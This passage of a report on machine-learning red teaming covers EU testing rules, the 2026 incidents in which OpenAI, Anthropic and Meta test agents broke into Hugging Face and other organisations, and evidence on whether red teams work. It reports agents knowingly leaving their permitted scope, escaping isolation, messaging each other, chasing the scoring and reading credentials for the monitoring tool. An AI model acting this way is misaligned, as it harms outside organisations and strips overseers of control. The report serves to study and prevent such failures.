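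After the second retest, the team can turn both sets of steps into an automatic test that runs whenever someone changes the database. Microsoft's RAMPART tool converts red-team findings into repeatable tests, according to SecurityBrief.

Deciding in advance who has authority matters more if the company hasn't yet launched the model, because delaying the launch is then the cheapest way to avoid the risk but also the option that the most people will resent. The company should decide who can order a delay before it has a particular product and deadline to argue about.

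### What the EU requires of banks

Google and Microsoft wrote their own rules and can change them, but many European financial companies must run their most demanding tests according to the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Authorities select the companies that must carry out *threat-led penetration testing*, normally at least once every three years. This is closer to a red-team exercise than to an ordinary penetration test, because the testers base their scenarios on threat intelligence and attack live systems that support critical or important functions.

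The usual method is TIBER-EU, a framework the European Central Bank published in 2018 and revised in 2025 to fit DORA. A small *control team* inside the company manages the test and keeps it secret, including from the blue team. The control team resembles CISA's trusted agents but has more formal duties, including managing the test's risks. Its leader can suspend the test if it threatens to cause real damage. The active attack lasts at least 12 weeks, so the testers have time to move slowly and the defenders have many chances to notice them.

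A compulsory purple-teaming exercise follows the attack. The testers and defenders first replay what each side did, then discuss what they could have done differently. If the defenders catch the testers so early that the test can't otherwise continue, the control team may use limited purple teaming to carry on, with the authority's approval. CISA's team similarly asked defenders to observe and report after they had cut off most of its access.

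A company may use its own red team only if the authority approves, and the authority must check that the team has enough dedicated resources and no conflicts of interest. The threat intelligence must still come from outside the company, which guards against the team inventing an enemy that suits its skills. At least every third test must use external testers. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must use external testers every time, however skilled their own teams are.

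DORA also differs from Google's rules in how it treats suppliers. A test can include a technology supplier's systems, but the bank must arrange the supplier's participation and remains fully responsible for complying with the law. This is more realistic than testing only the systems the bank owns, though it takes much more negotiation. After the test, the bank gives the authority a summary of the findings and its plans for fixing them, so a finance director who wanted to ignore a serious weakness would have to justify that decision to the authority.

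Neither DORA nor TIBER-EU singles out AI models. A fraud model that supports a bank's payments could fall within a test, but the testers might never attack it if they could reach the money sooner with a stolen password.

### What the AI Act requires of model developers

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of *general-purpose* models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which under the Act are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of these models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. These developers must also protect the models against theft and intrusion, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The invoice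 company's model does one narrow job, so these duties don't apply to it.

The Act doesn't require an internal red team. An annex on technical documentation gives red teaming as an example of adversarial testing, but Google treats the two as separate activities. The duty to do adversarial testing applies to the model, so a developer might satisfy it without simulating a whole attack on the finished product.

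A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter lists red teaming among the ways to evaluate a model, along with benchmarks and simulations. Signatories also agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone suitable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta declined. Outside evaluators make it harder for a company to overlook its own mistakes, but they use their own test environments, and in 2026 some of these turned out to be poorly isolated.

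### Tests that reached other organisations

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems. The companies were running capability evaluations, which measure how well a model can hack, rather than ordinary red-team exercises, which simulate an attacker against one's own company. But a red team that builds attacking agents, as Fabian recommends, will have to control the same kind of system.

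The largest incident was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part, it explained that it had reduced its models' safeguards to find out what they could do at their best. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from each other, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test would be scored.

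OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. It reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet from a third party's test environment and entered the systems of three organisations. Meta's case followed on 5 August. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Gold (2026) quotes Meta's explanation that Irregular, a testing company it uses, had mistakenly given a model internet access.

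| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose test environment? | Its own | A third party's | Irregular's |
| How did agents reach the internet? | They broke out | Access left open by mistake | Access left open by mistake |
| Who was affected? | Hugging Face, and some accounts on other services | Three unnamed organisations | One unnamed company |
| How did the developer find out? | A security alert, then its own investigation | A review of old test runs | Irregular told it |

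### Can an agent follow rules of engagement?

Human red teamers usually understand a list of permitted targets and can lose their jobs for ignoring it. OpenAI's agents sometimes recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but did it anyway, and METR examined the reasoning that led them to join in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that other agents declined, so the same rule had different effects on agents in the same test.

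An agent can go out of scope because it can't complete its task by permitted means. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the evaluation, and 93% of the problems that the agents discussed during the incident came from that group. Many of these problems had no intended solution, but the agents rarely gave up. An ML red team should check that its agent can reach the goal by permitted means, and tell it to stop and report if it can't.

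Unclear or false information also makes a scope harder to follow. Anthropic's models were told they had no internet access when they did, which may have led them to treat real systems as part of a simulation. In one case, a fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks testers to phrase each limit as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as a claim about the environment. If the invoice company's team invents a supplier for its agent to impersonate, the team should first check that no real business has the same name.

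Clear wording alone does not stop a model from leaving the permitted scope, however. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now wants hacking evaluations to run without internet access by default. Before each one, testers should check that there is no access and have the model try to escape from the environment under close supervision. A separate monitor should be given the permitted scope and end any run that leaves it.

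A red team can't copy all of this, because an agent that attacks a company's live network has to be connected to it. The team could instead limit the agent to a list of named machines, and enforce the list with equipment the agent can't change. A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shows the danger of looser limits. The institute had deliberately given one of Anthropic's models internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

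### When a contractor runs the test

Irregular told CNN that Meta's incident was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and that no agent had broken out of anything. It also said that no problems remained open and that it was preparing a paper on safe testing, as reported in The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. If Irregular's account is right, one flaw in its test setup affected two competing developers. Each customer of a respected specialist may assume that somebody else has already checked the basics.

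Anthropic had monitored some of its high-risk evaluations as they ran, but mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. It concedes that its security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to its new practices, and it paused external hacking evaluations while these were not in place. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* quotes the company as treating the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

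This is close to a bank's position under DORA, and it is a good rule for red teams too. If the invoice company hires outsiders to attack its model, the contract should specify who checks that the environment is sealed, who watches the exercise and how quickly the contractor must report a mistake. The company should also inspect the setup itself, because the contract only helps decide who pays if something goes wrong.

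### Who can stop a test?

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about similar behaviour, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The agents then caused an outage, and on 5 July the security team opened an incident. Its leaders didn't realise how significant the messages were, and had the affected service rebuilt. The evaluations then resumed, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet.

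Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The people who saw them may each have made a reasonable decision with what they knew. An outage looks like a technical fault to someone who doesn't know that the agents are talking to each other. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' reasoning, but didn't run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

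The company is now writing clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the decision made in June, when the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The new rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but that is a minor problem compared with an attack on another company.

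In a red-team exercise, every trusted agent should be able to order a stop without having to prove that something is wrong. Restarting should require at least two people, one of whom has read the activity log. The stop mechanism also has to be out of the AI agent's reach. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert.

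### Telling the people affected

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned this when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that it had already done so. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. It also found that its agents had used accounts on four other services during the incident, and said it would notify the services' owners.

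Anthropic identified its three incidents by 24 July and told the organisations on 27 July, although the earliest incident dated from April. According to The State of AI, the two organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third. An organisation that doesn't know about a break-in can't change its passwords or look for further damage, so prompt notification matters most when the victim hasn't noticed anything. Developers who signed the EU's code of practice also have five days to send the AI Office an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

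An ML red team can prepare by listing a security contact for every supplier and partner whose systems its agent might reach. If the agent gets out, the team should use its first message to report when the agent was active and which accounts and addresses it used, even if the team can't yet explain why the agent got out.

Independent researchers should help explain such incidents. METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of them and to have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In METR's own work at OpenAI, its three investigators spent six days on the premises and received more than a thousand transcripts. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

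OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into its own systems and its response, so METR couldn't say whether someone should have stopped the test in June. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, which METR says affected nothing important except where it notes otherwise. METR also acknowledges that a harsh report might have discouraged other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of its wording and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. A company that plans to use attacking agents could agree on an investigator's access and right to publish before its first exercise, when it has no embarrassing incident to hide.

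## Does it make an organisation safer?

An ML red team makes an organisation safer only if it finds weaknesses, somebody fixes them, and attackers then achieve less than they otherwise would. Companies publish plenty of evidence that their red teams find weaknesses, much less that anyone fixed them, and almost none that real attacks did less damage afterwards.

| Claim | Public evidence | Who produced it | Comparison |
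|---|---|---|---|
| The team finds weaknesses | Published cases and reviews of them | Mostly the organisations that did the testing | Sometimes with other tests of the same model |
| The weaknesses get fixed | A few described repairs, and repeated attacks on some models | Microsoft, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Models before and after training, or with a defence on and off |
| Real attacks do less harm | General statements | Google | None found |

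### Finding, fixing and preventing harm

Red teams do find weaknesses. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examined exercises on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the models at the DEF CON event. All six exercises revealed problems, although every model had already gone through other kinds of evaluation. However, the organisers did not publish the full cost of any of the six, so outsiders cannot tell whether ordinary penetration tests would have found more problems for the same money.

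There is less evidence about repairs. Of the five case studies in the paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues, only the FFmpeg case ends with a repair, and Microsoft's published totals leave repairs out. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have measured how much training on attacks improved their models, but the success rates they measured depend heavily on the choice of attacks and cover only one part of a product. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* calls red teaming "merely a performative exercise" unless the organisation tracks the findings, fixes them and checks the fixes.

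Most of the vulnerabilities that outside researchers reported have persisted, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. In one exception, researchers got ChatGPT to reveal its training data. They told OpenAI and published their paper 90 days later. OpenAI made the attack less likely to work, but only after the paper was published.

No published study seems to compare harm in organisations with and without an ML red team. Ordinary software security has some before-and-after figures. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) cite figures for Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices for catching flaws while engineers are still writing the software. Reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between two versions of the company's database server. Even these figures are weak evidence, because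 Microsoft didn't build a version of Vista without the new practices for comparison, and Vista differed from XP in many other ways.

### Did Google see attacks coming?

Google comes closest to claiming an effect on real attacks when it says its exercises helped it anticipate some later ones. The report by Fabian and Crisp doesn't name those attacks, date the exercises or describe what Google changed as a result, so outsiders can't check the claim.

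The claim may well be true, but it is weak evidence that the team made the company safer. The same report cites published research on prompt injection, data poisoning, model theft and training-data extraction, so someone who had only read those papers might have anticipated the same attacks. A team that simulates 20 different attacks will also probably see a few of them appear later, so judging its foresight requires knowing about the ones that did not. Anticipating an attack also helps only if the company acts before the attack arrives.

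A red team could make such claims checkable without revealing its secrets. Each January it could list the attacks it expects and publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if they were edited. A year or two later, it could release the list so that others could compare it with the attacks that occurred.

### What practitioners report

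For a 2020 paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed staff at 28 organisations about attacks on ML, speaking at each to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their ML systems. (The paper's introduction gives a different count, with 25 of the 28 lacking the right tools.) Only five had a working knowledge of such attacks, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, who worried more about phishing and malware, thought attacks on ML looked "futuristic". Most of the organisations were in security-sensitive fields such as healthcare and banking, so organisations in other fields may have been even less prepared.

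The paper says that Facebook had the first AI red team in industry and that red teaming of ML systems was unexplored elsewhere. This is odd because Microsoft says its own team started in 2018, but people may just have used the term loosely.

Since then, other organisations have produced much of what the paper recommended, including a shared catalogue of attacks (MITRE's ATLAS) and incident playbooks (published by CoSAI). Free testing tools are also easier to find, and several large companies have red teams. It is harder to say whether ordinary companies are better prepared. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) was inspired by the 2020 interviews, but its survey covered only 12 professionals, too few to show how much industry has changed. Some were recruited through posters at a 2023 conference. Participants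 with an education in security were more likely to worry about attacks on ML, while a background in ML made no clear difference.

In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) studied what happens to red teams inside organisations by interviewing 17 people in China, 15 of them for the formal study, about red teaming of generative AI. Only six of the 15 worked on AI risks inside a technology company. The others were university researchers, contractors and people on government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience. The study selected people who dealt with harmful content, so its findings apply less to simulated intrusions.

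Eleven participants said that red teaming began after developers had built the software, and four said it came just before release. By then, a serious finding can delay the launch. One red teamer recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the blue team should win. Another red teamer's team paused the sensors connected to a weather-prediction system. Furious managers ordered the attacks to stop, and the defenders had no way to repair the flaw. Red teams were also small, and their members were often junior. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers.

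These interviews show how a red team can find a serious weakness without making anyone safer, but not how often this happens. The study has no comparison group, such as companies that began testing earlier. Some of the problems may be specific to China. For example, one participant tested a government chatbot against an official list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords, which left little room to consider other harms.

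*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study based on 22 interviews, notes that companies often do their red teaming in confidential settings, which makes it hard to observe. The researchers asked participants about datasets and articles they had already published, to make them less likely to describe an idealised version of their work. This probably made the answers more accurate, but it also made people whose employers never let them publish unlikely to take part.

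### Is it security theatre?

*Security theatre* means measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. In the subtitle of *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and others at Carnegie Mellon University ask whether red teaming is a "Silver Bullet or Security Theater". They accept that red teaming finds problems other tests miss and that companies may use it well in private, but they object to companies and governments presenting it as an answer to every worry about AI.

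One criticism of red-teaming is that testers find what is easy to find. In some of the six exercises, members of the public or paid crowdworkers had less than an hour per task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Academic research has a similar bias. In a review of 104 papers, 69 dealt only with risks that people disagree about, such as hate speech, while 19 dealt only with risks that almost everyone would want to prevent, such as leaks of private information.

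Feffer and his co-authors also criticise how companies responded to the exercises. The companies often described their repairs vaguely, and none of the six exercises led a company to withhold its model. The researchers warn that red teaming could become a way to stamp products as approved.

The absence of withheld models is weaker evidence against red teaming than it seems, because the cases were all public and a company that abandons a model has little reason to publish a report about it. A company may also be right to release a model once it has fixed the problems. Most of the six exercises tested models for harmful answers, which Google would call adversarial testing. The criticism therefore applies less directly to the invoice exercise, which found a specific gap that engineers can close and the red team can retest.

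Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether AI red teaming works, and offer their own experience as a partial reply. They cite theoretical and experimental work suggesting that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, a sufficiently long prompt exists that will elicit it. Their aim, as with the break-fix cycles, is therefore to make attacks too expensive. A rational attacker will try an attack only if:

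pV > C

Here p is the chance of success, V is the value of succeeding and C is the cost of trying. In the invented example of the invoice gang, p is 5% and V is £600,000, so an attempt is worth £30,000 to the gang on average. If C is £10,000, the gang should go ahead. The company can deter it without a perfect fraud model, either by raising C above £30,000 or by cutting p below about 1.7%.

This is a sensible standard, but Microsoft's paper doesn't show that its red team meets it, because it doesn't report the cost of attacking a product before or after the repairs. The paper predicts that defenders will contain most prompt injections without eliminating them, as they have done with buffer overflows, a type of memory error that attackers widely exploited in the early 2000s.

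Later work supports both sides on different points. The critics could cite Ren and colleagues, whose participants often described red teaming as a last check before release, and OpenAI, which expects to be working on prompt injection against agents for years. However, companies have begun to publish repeated tests of their defences, which partly addresses the complaint about vague repairs. These tests cover models much better than they cover whole products or the people who defend them.

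Three of the critics later helped write *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha et al.), which suggests a way to report flaws that have no complete fix. A company would treat the general flaw as a class and each way of exploiting it as a vulnerability. In the invoice exercise, data poisoning is the class, and the ability to edit paid invoices is one vulnerability. Locking the invoices fixes that vulnerability but not the whole class, because a gang could still poison the data by selling the company real pencils. A report in this form would show a manager which vulnerabilities had been fixed and that the general flaw remained.

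### Would outsiders do better?

In 2025 a US government institute found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI's testing had missed. The agent can browse websites and carry out tasks for its user. Before the launch, 16 researchers in OpenAI's Red Teaming Network submitted 110 attack attempts, according to VentureBeat. Sixteen of the attempts exceeded the company's risk thresholds, and engineers used the results to write fixes.

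The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also had early access, which helped it understand how the system worked, and it later attacked the released version. OpenAI reports that the two flaws could, in certain circumstances, have let a sophisticated attacker control the computers the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but after further analysis it found a way around those protections.

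The case shows that outsiders can find serious flaws after a developer has tested and repaired a product, but not that they are better at finding them than the developer. The 16 researchers had doctorates relevant to biosafety, so they were probably looking for different problems, and CAISI had no chance to find anything OpenAI had already fixed.

Different kinds of tester have different advantages:

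| Tester | Access | Independence | Main cost to the company | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal ML red team | Potentially very broad, all year | Low | Salaries | The employer decides |
| Contractor | Whatever the contract allows | Limited, since the client pays | Fees | The contract decides |
| Non-profit evaluator | By invitation, sometimes deep | Fairly high, but it needs to be invited back | Staff time and supervision | Depends on the agreement |
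| Government institute | Public products, and more if the developer agrees | High | Staff time | Depends on the agreement and on secrecy rules |
| Bug bounty hunter | Usually only what customers can use | High, although the company judges the report | Rewards and staff to check reports | The programme's rules decide |

Hiring outsiders doesn't remove commercial pressure. The two red teamers in China who described managers wanting the blue team to win were both contractors. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* points out that employees may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, while outsiders may recommend it but usually can't enforce it. It also cites a survey in which 98% of respondents from leading AI laboratories and related fields agreed that developers should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models, though the survey measured support for outside testing rather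 than how much it helps.

Evaluators who are given deep access may also have to limit what they publish. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI, where they could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could also remove sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified the fixes.

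Contractors can introduce mistakes of their own. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that OpenAI, too, had a test at Irregular in which a model reached the internet and attacked a real website. The article recommends that contracts let a customer find out, even months later, whether its tests used a configuration that turned out to be faulty. This requires the contractor to record the setup of every test.

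Bug bounties bring in many more people, and the company pays only for reports it accepts. According to Blockchain News, OpenAI announced a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 that covers attacks such as prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, even if they don't count as traditional security vulnerabilities. But a bounty hunter couldn't lawfully run the invoice exercise, which starts with taking over an employee's account. A company with an ML red team would do well to reserve it for exercises that need inside access and use outsiders to retest the most important fixes.

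### A study that could settle the matter

A large company could learn a lot by introducing its ML red team gradually. Suppose it has 24 business units, each of which relies on an AI system. It divides them at random into four groups of six, and a new group begins regular exercises every six months. Before the first group starts, and every six months after that, an outside team attacks all 24 units:

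| Month | Units with exercises | Units still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 |
| 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 18 | 18 | 6 |
| 24 | 24 | 0 |

The outside team spends the same number of days on each unit and doesn't know which ones have started exercises. It chooses its own scenarios, so a unit can't do well just by fixing what the internal team found. The main result is whether the attack reaches its goal. The outside team also records how many hours it needed, which would test Microsoft's argument about raising the cost of attacks.

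Units should be compared at the same date because all of them may improve over time, for example when a supplier releases a better model. The waiting units should also get the same amount of money for ordinary security work, or the study might show only that spending more on security helps. Fabian and Crisp themselves say that traditional measures, such as properly locking down systems and models, can significantly reduce the risk from many attacks on AI.

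The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose the outside team reaches its goal in 60% of units without exercises (p₁) and 40% of units with them (p₂). For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tests needed in each condition is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 94

The schedule above provides only 60 tests in each condition. Repeated tests of the same unit provide less information than tests of separate units, and the first and last rounds do not have both waiting and active units to compare. Several companies would therefore have to follow the same plan and combine their results.

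If the red team finds a flaw in one unit and the company fixes it everywhere, the waiting units also become safer, and the study will underestimate the team's value. The company shouldn't withhold an urgent repair to protect the experiment, but it should record which repairs reached the waiting units. Assigning whole companies at random would avoid most of this problem but would be much harder to arrange.

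Even this study would measure simulated attacks, so the companies should also count real incidents and losses. But attacks on AI systems may be too rare for two years of data to show a difference. Financial authorities could help collect more data through the tests that DORA already requires. They could ask some banks, chosen at random, to include attacks on their fraud models in these tests, then compare their later losses with those at similar banks that were not asked.
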